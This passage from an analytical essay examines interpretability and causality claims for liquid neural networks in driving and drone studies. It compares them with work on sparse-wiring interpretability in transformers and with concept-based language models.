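The researchers also used principal component analysis to look for a simple pattern in the neurons' combined activity. This method finds the weighted sum of the neurons' activities that varies most during a drive, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If one component captures most of the variation, a single number almost describes the network's state. They left out the steering output to see how well the internal neurons alone reflected the driving.

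| Network | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|
| NCP | 92% |
| CNN | 83% |
| CT-RNN | 60% |
| LSTM | 51% |

According to Hasani, only the NCP's first component took different values on bends and on straight stretches, and its second component captured most of the fine control. So a person can follow the broad state of the NCP by watching one number. The first component explains 92% of the variation in the neurons' activity. Hasani describes this as 92% of "the entire driving profile", but the figure doesn't measure how well the component predicts the steering.

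A high percentage is also weak evidence that a network is interpretable. The CNN came second, with 83%, although it is by far the largest of the four systems. Size also affects the comparison because a small group of signals usually needs fewer components than a large one, and the NCP has at most 18 internal neurons to summarise while the LSTM has 64.

The result even counts against the idea that each neuron has its own job. If one component captures 92% of the variation, most of the neurons' activity is a scaled or inverted copy of the same signal. That makes sense in a network whose only output is the curvature of the path. The "left-turn" and "right-turn" interneurons may largely reflect one quantity with opposite signs. The remaining 8% could still matter for steering, but testing that requires changing the neurons and observing the effect.

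### Changing a neuron

In the inspections in the thesis's driving chapter, the researchers didn't switch off the left-turn interneuron to see whether the car still took left bends, or hold it at its left-turn value on a straight road to see whether the car drifted left. Switching off each of the 19 neurons in turn would have taken 19 runs through a recording. They also didn't use the maps to predict how the controller would steer on a road it hadn't yet driven.

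They did have a suitable method, which they apply to LSTMs in the next chapter of the thesis. They take single cells out of a trained LSTM and feed each one a simple test signal, such as a sudden step or a smooth wave. They measure how strongly the cell responds and how long it takes to settle, and use the results to predict which cells matter most to the network. Then they remove cells and check the predictions against the network's accuracy. Hasani reports that the method works on four kinds of sequential data and scales to LSTMs with millions of parameters. In this respect, the thesis has better evidence about the cells of an ordinary recurrent network than about the liquid neurons in the car.

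It would also help to know whether the neuron maps are useful to anyone besides the people who made them. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes this kind of test for CW-Net, a different system that explains a car's behaviour in terms of concepts. Researchers asked nine experts from the self-driving company Motional and 30 non-experts to predict what a vehicle would do. In a separate study of 99 people, they compared the concept explanations with plain information about speed and steering. The explanations improved people's predictions, even when the car did something surprising. Researchers could test the NCP similarly by showing people its neuron maps for half of a new route and asking them to predict the steering on the rest.

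## What "causal" means for liquid networks

Recording a neuron's activity doesn't show whether a car turned because of the bend or the trees beside it. The developers say liquid networks identify the real cause, and support this with a theorem and hundreds of drone flights. But "causal" has at least four meanings here, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Four meanings

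Engineers call a system causal if its output depends only on past and present inputs. Any network that steers a vehicle in real time has this property, because later camera frames don't exist yet. LSTMs have it too, as do transformers that generate text from left to right, so it doesn't distinguish liquid networks from either.

"Causal" can also mean that a network relies on the parts of a scene that matter for its task. A network trained to fly a drone to a red cube is causal in this sense if its commands depend on the cube and not on the trees behind it.

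A network can also have the mathematical form of a causal model, with separate terms for the different ways an input can act on it. The equation has this form regardless of what the network learns in training.

The most demanding meaning of "causal" is that the network has learned what causes what in the world. A network can rely on the cube without having learned this. For example, a drone that has learned to fly towards anything red will pass every test in which the cube is the only red object. But it hasn't learned what makes the cube the target, and it will also fly towards a red car.

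Vorbach and colleagues use several of these meanings in one argument. They count a differential equation as a causal structure because the system's past determines its near future. That is only prediction, and a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. They then identify the causes of a drone's next move with the "learned attention profile on the input images", and say that NCPs "can learn the true causation of a given task". They try to connect these claims with a theorem about the form of the equation.

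### Dynamic causal models

Neuroscientists use dynamic causal models to work out from recordings how brain regions influence one another. For a single region with activity x and a single input I, the equation is

dx/dt = (K + B·I)x + C·I

K sets how the activity changes without input, C sets how strongly the input directly affects it, and B sets how much the input alters K. (K is usually written as A, but A already stands for the reversal potential here.) With several regions, K, B and C become tables of numbers, and K also sets how each region affects the others.

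If K = −1, B = −0.5 and C = 2, activity fades to 0 with a time constant of 1 second when there is no input. With an input of 1, the equation becomes dx/dt = −1.5x + 2, so the activity approaches 1.33 with a time constant of 0.67 seconds. Vorbach and colleagues call the direct push (C) an external intervention and the change in coupling (B) an internal one.

A liquid neuron can do exactly the same. Suppose it has no connections from other neurons and its synapse's strength is proportional to the input, so that f = wI. The LTC equation then becomes

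dx/dt = (−1/τ − wI)x + wA·I

This is a dynamic causal model with K = −1/τ, B = −w and C = wA. Setting τ = 1, w = 0.5 and A = 4 reproduces the example.

In a real liquid network f is a curved function, so the match is only approximate. Vorbach and colleagues let f be the tanh of a weighted sum, with weight W on the input and weight W_r on the network's own activity. They define C as the sensitivity of dx/dt to the input when x is 0, and B as the rate at which that sensitivity changes with x. Their results, slightly rearranged, are

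C = W(1 − f²)A

B = −W(1 − f²)[1 + 2W_r·f·(A − x)]

In a dynamic causal model, B and C are constants. In a liquid network, they vary with f, and therefore with the input. For a neuron with W = 1, A = 1 and no other connections, B is −1 and C is 1 when the input is 0, but they are −0.42 and 0.42 when the input is 1. The paper accurately says at one point that liquid networks "resemble" a simple dynamic causal model, but its theorem makes the stronger claim that they form one.

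The symbols also refer to different things. In brain research, x is the activity of a region the researcher has named, and I is usually a stimulus the researcher controls. In a drone, the inputs to the liquid neurons are unlabelled features from the image network.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steep it can be. *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023) adds the conditions that f must be bounded and always increasing.

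In their proof, Vorbach and colleagues first cite an earlier result that the network's equations have exactly one solution from any starting point. They then derive the formulas for B and C, which show that an input can affect both the neuron's state and its coupling, and that changing the weights changes these effects. They conclude from this that the network can account for internal and external interventions.

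The proof doesn't involve a task, training data or the world outside the network. It also holds for random weights, so an untrained network that fails at its task is as causal in this sense as a trained one.

"Intervention" also has a weaker meaning here than in causal inference. There, intervening means setting a variable from outside, cutting it off from its normal causes, and a good causal model predicts the result. In the theorem, B and C only describe how the network's own state responds to its input.

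The paper also makes an argument about training. Because the solution is unique, a computer can trace the network's activity backwards to work out how to adjust the weights. Vorbach and colleagues conclude that training helps the network learn "the causal mapping". But the calculation shows only that standard methods can train a liquid network, not that training will favour a true cause over something else that fits the data equally well.

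Nor does the theorem clearly separate liquid networks from their rivals. The paper rules out neural ODEs, in which a neural network sets dx/dt from the current state, because the basic version has no input term. But the continuous-time recurrent network in the car study, whose neurons have fixed time constants, does receive inputs. Applying the same calculation to it gives

C = W(1 − f²)

B = −2W·W_r·f·(1 − f²)

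If W, W_r and A are all 1, x is 0 and f is 0.5, both neurons have C = 0.75, but B is −0.75 for this ordinary neuron and −1.5 for the liquid one. The input affects the ordinary neuron's coupling half as much, but both pass the test. The main difference is that an ordinary neuron without recurrent connections has a B of zero, while a liquid neuron's speed still responds to the input.

The published paper writes the ordinary network's equation without an input, so this comparison doesn't come up. (In the August 2021 preprint, Vorbach and colleagues left the input out of the liquid network's equation as well, then put it back for the proof.)

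They also state that LSTMs are not causal models. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they concede that an LSTM's gates could count as an implicit intervention and say they know of no direct relation between LSTMs and dynamic causal models that they could use to prove it. The absence of a proof doesn't show that LSTMs aren't causal models.

### How a network learns the wrong cause

A network whose equation can represent causes can still learn the wrong ones. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this happens when a network learns by copying an expert, the method used to train the liquid car and drone controllers.

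Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard may fit the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but it fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking. A network of identical design without the dashboard in its input has to respond to the pedestrian in front of the car, and drives well.

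A liquid neuron could make the same mistake. Suppose the dashboard light feeds a neuron that controls the brake, with τ = 1 second, A = 1, and f equal to 4 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. The neuron rises towards 0.8 while the light is on and falls back towards 0 afterwards. Its B and C are not zero, so the theorem does not exclude it. Its output would track the recorded braking closely, but a car controlled by it would hit the pedestrian.

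de Haan and colleagues showed that the problem occurs in practice. They trained networks to play Atari games from recordings, and for some of them they printed a symbol on the screen showing the player's previous action. In Pong, the networks that saw the symbol had lower errors on unseen recordings but scored worse when they actually played.

They also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. Giving a network the car's recent path lowered its error on recordings from 0.989 to 0.834, but the car drove only about half as far, and its average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. Recent history helps a driver, but it also shows what the expert was just doing, and copying that is often an easy way to fit the data. Liquid networks are at risk of this problem because their hidden state carries history.

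In general, recordings alone can't reveal what causes what, so de Haan and colleagues propose intervening. They train one network that can act with any subset of its input features hidden. They then look for the right subset either by running the network and scoring the results, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where versions with different features hidden disagree.

The liquid drone controllers had no such step. If they learned the true causes, the reason must be their architecture, the choice of training data, or both.

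### Simulated flights

Vorbach and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. A program that knew the obstacles' positions flew a drone, and the networks learned to copy its direction of flight from camera images. The three tasks were flying to a red cube less than 25 metres away, chasing a cube that moved along a path of 20 to 30 metres, and flying past several cubes in turn (a "hike").

The comparison networks were an LSTM, two other continuous-time recurrent networks (an ODE-RNN and a CT-GRU), and a convolutional network that used only the current frame. This comparison was fairer than the one in the car because every recurrent network had 32 neurons, the same image network design and the same learning rate.

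All training took place in clear weather. The table shows how often each network succeeded in 50 test runs per condition.

| Task | NCP | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CT-GRU | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cube, clear | 48% | 24% | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Fixed cube, fog | 40% | 22% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Fixed cube, light rain | 52% | 22% | 18% | 60% | 32% |
| Fixed cube, heavy rain | 60% | 4% | 2% | 32% | 2% |
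| Fixed cube, sometimes hidden | 32% | 20% | 24% | 28% | 4% |
| Moving cube, clear | 78% | 66% | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| Moving cube, fog | 52% | 62% | 42% | 36% | 42% |
| Moving cube, light rain | 84% | 56% | 62% | 48% | 54% |
| Moving cube, heavy rain | 54% | 44% | 44% | 42% | 28% |
| Hike, clear | 30% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The NCP did best in eight of the ten conditions. On the hike, it had 15 successes against two for the nearest rival, a lead that is hard to attribute to chance. In the simplest condition, it beat the CT-GRU by only 24 runs to 20, which could easily be chance.

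(The paper's text and table don't always agree. The text gives the CNN 14% when the cube was sometimes hidden, and says that heavy rain made every network worse, although the NCP reached the fixed cube more often in heavy rain than in clear weather.)

Errors on recordings again did not reliably predict how well a network flew the drone. On the forest version of the hike, the ODE-RNN had the best score on held-out recordings, at −0.896 on a scale where −1 is perfect, while the NCP scored −0.676. But the ODE-RNN completed two of its 50 hikes. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary small errors that take the drone to places the recordings never covered.

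The results fit the theorem only loosely. The CT-GRU, which Vorbach and colleagues class as non-causal, did best at reaching the fixed cube in light rain. The NCP's saliency maps centred on the cube, but the network still failed to reach it in more than half of the clear-weather runs, so whatever the maps capture is not enough for a drone to complete the task.

### Flights in woods and on a patio

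Chahine and colleagues moved the test outdoors. They trained six networks on recordings of a human pilot flying a drone in the woods, then ran each network on board the drone at four sites. The drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to come within 2 metres of the chair and keep it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. Each network made 40 flights per site, so the six networks made 960 flights in total.

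| Network | Training woods | Nearby woods | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The patio was the hardest site because the researchers put other chairs in view, including red ones. The two liquid networks did substantially better there than the best alternative, the LSTM. The CfC succeeded in 27 of 40 flights and the NCP in 21, compared with 11 for the LSTM.

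The paper's abstract contains a stronger claim, that this level of robustness is "exclusive to liquid networks" in both their forms. On the lawn, though, the LSTM succeeded 25 times, while the two liquid networks, the NCP and the CfC, succeeded 23 and 36 times. The gap between the two liquid networks was larger than the gap between the CfC and the LSTM.

The theorem covers only the differential equation, not the formula that replaces it in the CfC, so it can't explain why the CfC flew best. Chahine and colleagues call both types of network causal, but the proof would need to be extended to cover the CfC.

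The CfC also did well when the researchers made the task harder:

- From 20 metres, twice the usual distance, it reached the chair in nine of 10 flights. The NCP managed five, the ODE-RNN one and the others none. From 30 metres, the CfC managed two and the NCP one.
- On the lawn, turning the chair halved the LSTM's success rate but lowered the CfC's by only about 10%. Covering half the chair with a curtain lowered the LSTM's by 60% and the CfC's by 30%, while the NCP and the ODE-RNN did as well as before.
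- On a hike past three chairs, with decoys nearby, the CfC completed 14 of 20 runs and the LSTM six.
- When someone kept moving the chair around the lawn, the CfC followed it for an average of 8.8 stops and the LSTM for 5.8.

The hikes relied on a separate program that made rare practical use of the network's saliency map. When the bright patch on the map grew large enough, the program took control and flew the drone upwards until the next chair could come into view.

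The same study shows that a network can produce a good map and still behave badly. In two cases, the LSTM's image network picked out the chair, but the drone flew away from it or towards something else. Chahine and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's controller and image network had learned incompatible representations.

The researchers built some of the causal structure into the training data. They cropped photographs containing the target in steps, so that the target seemed to move to the centre and grow. They labelled each frame with a turn command proportional to the target's distance from the centre. In these artificial flights, the target's position determined the command, whatever was in the background. Adding these flights made the training set more than 2.5 times as large.

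Every network trained on the same data, so these artificial flights don't explain the CfC's lead, but they affect the causal interpretation. Chahine and colleagues set two conditions for understanding the task. The network must not command forward flight merely because the images show the drone already moving forward, and it must follow the target rather than other things that happened to appear with it in training. They report that, with the extra data, almost all the networks met the first condition. Architecture therefore made little difference on the condition closest to the dashboard light example.

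### From a simulated room to a real lawn

In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) set a harder test by training only in simulation. They built a realistic model of an indoor flight room from 430 phone photographs and added red and blue spheres. The drone had to approach a sphere, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue.

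The liquid networks were CfCs with 34 neurons. One learned from images recorded at rates varying from one to 10 a second, and received the time since the last image as an extra input. Two others learned from images at fixed rates of three and nine a second. The only non-liquid network was an LSTM trained at three images a second.

| Network | Simulated room (100 runs) | Real room (40 runs) | Real lawn (40 runs) |
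|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, varying rate | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 images a second | 79% | 55% | not flown |
| CfC, 9 images a second | 64% | 55% | not flown |
| LSTM, 3 images a second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The figures for the simulated room cover only the first sphere. The LSTM did about as well there as the fixed-rate CfCs, but it fell far behind in the real room and never succeeded on the lawn. Later, the varying-rate CfC flew past five outdoor markers in a row, though it was trained on a model of one room.

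The study doesn't show that liquid dynamics were responsible, because the LSTM had just over 300,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as each CfC. A large network can memorise more of the simulated room, including its flaws. Quach and colleagues chose the LSTM because it had been the best non-liquid network in the earlier flights, but they didn't include a small one.

Their results also show how much the training data mattered. In a simpler simulator, they ran each network at three images a second on a course of 100 spheres. The CfC trained at that rate passed 83.4 spheres on average. The CfC trained at nine images a second passed 2.3, hardly more than the LSTM's 1.4. The two CfCs had the same equation, number of neurons and training flight paths. If the equation alone made a network learn the task's true causes, both should have learned them.

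The colour rule is a small causal test, because the sphere's colour is supposed to determine the turn. In the real room, the CfC trained at three images a second succeeded on 85% of blue targets but only 25% of red ones. The varying-rate CfC was more even, succeeding on 70% of blue targets and 80% of red ones. Some of the failures may have come from the approach rather than the turn, but a network that had fully learned the rule shouldn't do so much worse with one colour.

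### Could something else explain the flights?

Chahine and colleagues have a good reply to doubts about the theorem. They write that their main interest was task understanding, "not causality in the abstract". Standard causal methods need a known task structure or a small number of variables, and a stream of camera images has neither. So the sensible test is to change the scene and see whether the drone still completes its task.

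Moving the drone from a forest to a patio is an intervention in the usual sense, and it replaces almost everything in the picture except the chair. A drone that relied on the trees to find its way should fail, but the CfC mostly didn't, which is real evidence that its steering depended on the chair. The evidence from new seasons is weaker, because the training images already included summer, autumn and winter.

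It's harder to say why the CfC relied on the chair. A small network with few connections may not have the capacity to memorise a forest, and so may learn to rely on the one feature that works everywhere. In that case, any method of restricting a network might have the same effect. De Haan and colleagues mention one such method, dropout, which randomly hides inputs during training. Other researchers had used it to stop driving networks from copying their own past actions.

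Several controls would help to separate these explanations:

- Give the liquid neurons a fixed time constant, keeping the same wiring and a similar number of parameters. If success falls, the input-dependent speed was doing something useful.
- Train an LSTM with as few connections as the liquid network, and another with dropout. If they also fly well on the patio, small size or regularisation (restricting a network so that it doesn't fit accidents in its training data) would be enough.
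- Freeze one image network for all the controllers and repeat the training, the same controls that the car study lacked. Chahine and colleagues selected one model of each type using its error on recordings, so their 40 flights per site measure how reliable that model was, and not how much results vary between training runs.

The 2021 simulations controlled for the number of neurons, so size is a less likely explanation for the NCP's lead there. But the NCP was also sparsely wired, so those results can't separate the effect of the wiring from that of the liquid neurons.

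A more direct test would add a false cause to the training data. Researchers could put a small light showing the pilot's previous command in the corner of each training image, as de Haan and colleagues did with Atari games, then switch it on and off at random during test flights. If the liquid network ignored the light while an equally small and sparse LSTM followed it, that would be strong evidence that liquid dynamics help a network find the right cause. If both followed it, the earlier successes probably depended on training data that lacked such a shortcut.

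Independent replication would help too. The 2024 flights repeated the pattern of the 2023 flights on a new task with the same model of drone, but all three drone studies come from Rus's laboratory at MIT, and Hasani is an author of each. Others could start with the simulations, since Vorbach and colleagues released their code and data, and the paper's reviews are public.

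## Whether size, sparse wiring or liquid dynamics makes a network readable

A neural circuit policy has fewer neurons than a large conventional network, fewer connections per neuron, and neurons that follow the liquid equation. If a person finds the 19-neuron driving controller easier to follow than a convolutional network with five million parameters, any of these three differences could be the reason.

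If liquid networks are readable because they are small, that advantage can't extend to a model with billions of parameters. If they are readable because their wiring is sparse, engineers could get the same benefit by wiring other kinds of network sparsely. The advantage is specific to liquid networks only if it comes from the equation that governs their neurons.

Separating the effects of these three factors would take eight networks, one for every combination of small or large, sparse or fully connected, and liquid or ordinary neurons. Researchers would train each network several times on the outputs of the same frozen image network, check that they all perform equally well, and apply the same readability test to each. Comparing two networks that differ only in neuron type would show what neuron type contributes. Comparisons across all eight would also show whether the effect of one factor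 depends on another, for example whether sparse wiring helps only in large networks.

"Same size" could mean the same number of neurons or the same number of parameters. These differ because a liquid synapse has about four trained parameters and an ordinary one has one, so the researchers would need to make both comparisons. Two studies by the developers and their colleagues each cover part of this design.

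### Matching neurons to strategies

In the first study, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) kept the number of neurons roughly equal and tested whether single neurons match recognisable strategies. This is the decision-tree paper mentioned earlier, which is also titled *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*.

The researchers ran a trained controller and recorded each neuron's activity along with the true state of the robot, such as a pendulum's angle and speed. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the state using at most three yes-or-no questions. Each route through the tree counts as a strategy. For one neuron in the pendulum controller, the tree has four routes. One applies when the pendulum is turning quickly in one direction. Otherwise, the route depends on whether the pendulum is leaning far to one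 side, far to the other, or somewhere in between. A second tree predicts the strategy from the neuron's activity, for use when the robot's true state is unknown.

These trees describe neurons, whereas the tree that Rus told VentureBeat about describes steering choices.

The researchers then scored the networks in three ways:

- Variance is how much a neuron's activity varies while the robot follows one strategy. Lower is better.
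- The mutual information gap compares the neuron that carries the most information about a strategy with the runner-up. A strategy that the robot uses half the time has an uncertainty of one bit. If the best neuron supplies 0.7 bits and the runner-up 0.3, the gap is 0.4. A correction allows for strategies that overlap, such as moving forward quickly and moving forward slowly.
- Modularity is high if each neuron carries information about one strategy and little about the others.

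The gap agreed best with how short and simple the extracted explanations were, although that is not an independent check because both come from the same trees. The table shows the gap on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot run, and steering a car from camera images. The researchers examined layers of four, ten and eight neurons respectively. (The LSTM has two stored values per unit, so it had twice as many.)

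| Network | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| Fully connected, no memory | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 |

The NCP came first on every task, and its small size can't be the reason because the others were small too. The CfC, a liquid network with dense wiring, came fourth once and fifth twice. So liquid dynamics are not enough, at least in the CfC's simplified form, and sparse wiring looks like the better explanation. But the study didn't include a sparse network with ordinary neurons, so it doesn't show whether sparse wiring is enough by itself.

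The NCP's lead is less consistent on the other scores. The LSTM had lower variance on the pendulum, and both the LSTM and the GRU had higher modularity in driving. The decision trees' settings also affect the comparison. Requiring each strategy to cover at least 20% of the pendulum data raised the fully connected network's gap to 0.380, above the NCP's 0.343.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the conditions they inferred from a neuron's activity were true of the robot. On the pendulum, 47% were true for the NCP, compared with 24% to 30% for the other networks, so most of the conditions inferred from the NCP were still false. In driving, 60% were true for the NCP and 62% for the GRU.

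The study includes a kind of test that the 2020 driving study lacked. The researchers used the trees to guess which of the driving NCP's eight command neurons were unimportant. They chose two that mostly tracked the car's speed, which matters little for staying in lane, and a third that had no usable tree. With any one of these three removed, the car still completed at least 97% of its route without a crash, compared with 3% to 29% when any one of the other five was removed. The trees therefore predicted which neurons the controller could do without, but not what the car would do without one of the others.

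In a small human study, ten people saw a camera image and the extracted rules, then chose which of two steering angles the controller would produce. They were right 64.8% of the time with the NCP's rules and 60.3% with other networks' rules, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Satisfaction differed much more. People accepted the NCP's rules as helpful 97% of the time, compared with 81% for the others, which suggests that an explanation can please people without making their predictions much better.

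An appendix applies the same method to a transformer. Decision Transformer controls a robot by predicting its next action from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next word. On the running task, it had lower variance than the NCP (0.007 against 0.011) and about the same modularity (0.981 against 0.979), but a smaller gap (0.167 against 0.216). It also ran far better, with a reward of about 10,000 against the NCP's 5,800. The comparison is rough, because the researchers examined 128 of the transformer's internal values and had to compress them to keep the rules manageable. There were many more of these values than liquid neurons, but individually they were not clearly harder to match to strategies.

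### Chemical and electrical synapses

In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) varied the neuron type and the wiring separately in a simulated lane-keeping task. This second study included the sparse network with ordinary neurons that the first one lacked.

The two neuron types correspond to two kinds of connection in the brain. At an electrical synapse, current flows directly from one cell to the next, in proportion to the difference in voltage. Farsang and colleagues show that this leads to the CT-RNN, the ordinary network with fixed time constants. At a chemical synapse, the first cell releases a substance that opens channels in the second. The number of open channels depends on the first cell's activity, and the resulting current, which is the liquid neuron's f(A − x), pulls the second cell towards a fixed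 voltage.

The researchers measured readability by calculating how closely each neuron's activity correlated with the curvature of the road, ignoring the sign of the correlation, and averaging the result over all neurons. They also counted how often each network drove off the road in 125 runs per season with heavy noise added to the camera image.

| Neurons and wiring | Parameters | Correlation with road, summer / winter | Crashes in heavy noise, summer / winter |
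|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid, sparse | 1,833 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 11% / 1% |
| 19 liquid, full | 6,365 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 18% / 2% |
| 19 ordinary, sparse | 482 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 20% / 8% |
| 64 ordinary, sparse | 1,828 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 5% / 3% |
| 64 ordinary, full | 8,320 | 0.40 / 0.32 | 68% / 25% |

The first and third rows differ only in neuron type, and their correlations are almost the same. The last two rows differ only in wiring, and the sparse network's correlation is higher by 0.17 in summer and 0.20 in winter. Shrinking the sparse ordinary network from 64 neurons to 19 raises the correlation by about another 0.1. By this measure, wiring and size both matter, but liquid neurons add very little to a network that is already small and sparse.

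Liquid dynamics might add more to readability in a fully connected network. The 19 fully connected liquid neurons followed the road as well as the sparse ones did, and Farsang and colleagues conclude that liquid neurons remain interpretable whatever the wiring. But the fully connected ordinary network had 64 neurons, so its low score could be due to its size. Testing 19 fully connected ordinary neurons would show whether size was the cause.

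Correlation with the road is also a questionable measure of readability, since a network in which every neuron copied the steering signal would score almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues designed their gap to detect neurons with distinct roles, so the two studies define readability differently.

The effect of liquid neurons on driving depends on whether the networks being compared have the same number of neurons or the same number of parameters. When both networks had 19 sparsely wired neurons, the liquid one crashed less often than the ordinary one. When both had about 1,830 parameters, the liquid one crashed more often in summer and slightly less often in winter.

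The saliency maps also differed mainly by wiring. The sparse networks' maps highlighted the road and its edges regardless of neuron type, while the fully connected networks' maps also included irrelevant scenery. This casts doubt on the usual reading of the 2020 maps, because that study compared sparsely wired liquid neurons with fully connected ordinary ones. But the sparse liquid network's maps changed least when the researchers added noise. As in the 2020 study, the maps come only from the image network.

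### Neurons with several purposes

Both studies treat the neuron as the natural unit to describe. This is harder to justify in larger networks, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they serve several unrelated purposes. A neuron in a language model might respond to both dates and cookery, so a researcher who sees it activate can't tell which one triggered it, and switching it off could disrupt the model's handling of both.

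One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several of them. Two neurons can represent three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If neuron 1 is at −0.5, the concept could be B or C, and only the value of neuron 2 distinguishes them. If A and B occur together, their patterns add up to 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0.87 on neuron 2, and a later layer that compares this sum with each pattern will detect both concepts at half strength. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics in text.

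The lane-keeping controller may be easy to read partly because its task is narrow, which is a fourth difference from a large general-purpose model. It outputs a single number and needs few concepts, whereas a language model has to handle a huge variety of them.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that most neurons in ordinary dense networks seem to perform many distinct functions. Neurons may still be useful units for analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced a language model's behaviour to sets of neurons as sparse as the features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for untangling a model's activity. Few neurons are therefore needed to explain a given behaviour, but each may also take part in others.

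### Transformers with most connections removed

If sparse wiring makes small controllers more readable, it might do the same for transformers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested this at OpenAI by training small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models had neither worm-inspired wiring nor liquid neurons.

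The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other part of the network frozen at its average activity. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

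The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit can choose the closing mark without the rest of the model, and deleting circuits like this one badly damages the model's performance.

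Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and uses a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. When they tested the complete model, it did fail on long lists, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. This meets a demanding standard of interpretability, because the researchers used their description of the mechanism to predict an error that nobody had yet seen.

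The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, partly because chips are built to multiply dense tables of numbers. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some nodes were still polysemantic. The researchers explained three circuits in detail, chosen for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

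Small circuits can also be misleading. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly reproduced the size advantage, then tested the search method on the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. A sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. In other circuits, nodes had different roles than in the full model. Drori froze unused parts at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The fault lies in the search method, so these results don't show that sparse training fails.

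Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model and 1.5% in a dense one. This comparison is the clearest evidence that sparse wiring helps, because the two models had the same architecture and neuron type. The figure was 15% in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, so at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model still had no reliable short description.

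*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse in a trained model, which avoids the expense of training a sparse model from scratch. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only about 40–50% of the attention heads that mattered most for two tasks were the same before and after this change, so an explanation of the sparse version only partly explains the original.

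### A language model with labelled concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, designed Steerling-8B to express its internal activity as a set of concepts near the end of its computation. These concepts determine the next word, so the approach doesn't rely on readable neurons or sparse weights. The model has about eight billion parameters, in the same range as some of Liquid AI's models. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026), Guide Labs' chief executive, Adebayo, says the model uses about 33,000 concepts that the company labelled in the training data and 100,000 that the model discovered, plus a remainder that no concept covers.

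Adebayo claims that users can trace any word the model writes to its input, to concepts and to training documents. He also says that suppressing the relevant concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29% without retraining. According to Guide Labs' technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with roughly two to 16 times as much computing. The company also claims that capability and interpretability improve together as its models grow. If so, its method needs far less computing than weight sparsity, but it also explains less, because a list of the concepts behind a word doesn't show how the earlier layers computed them.

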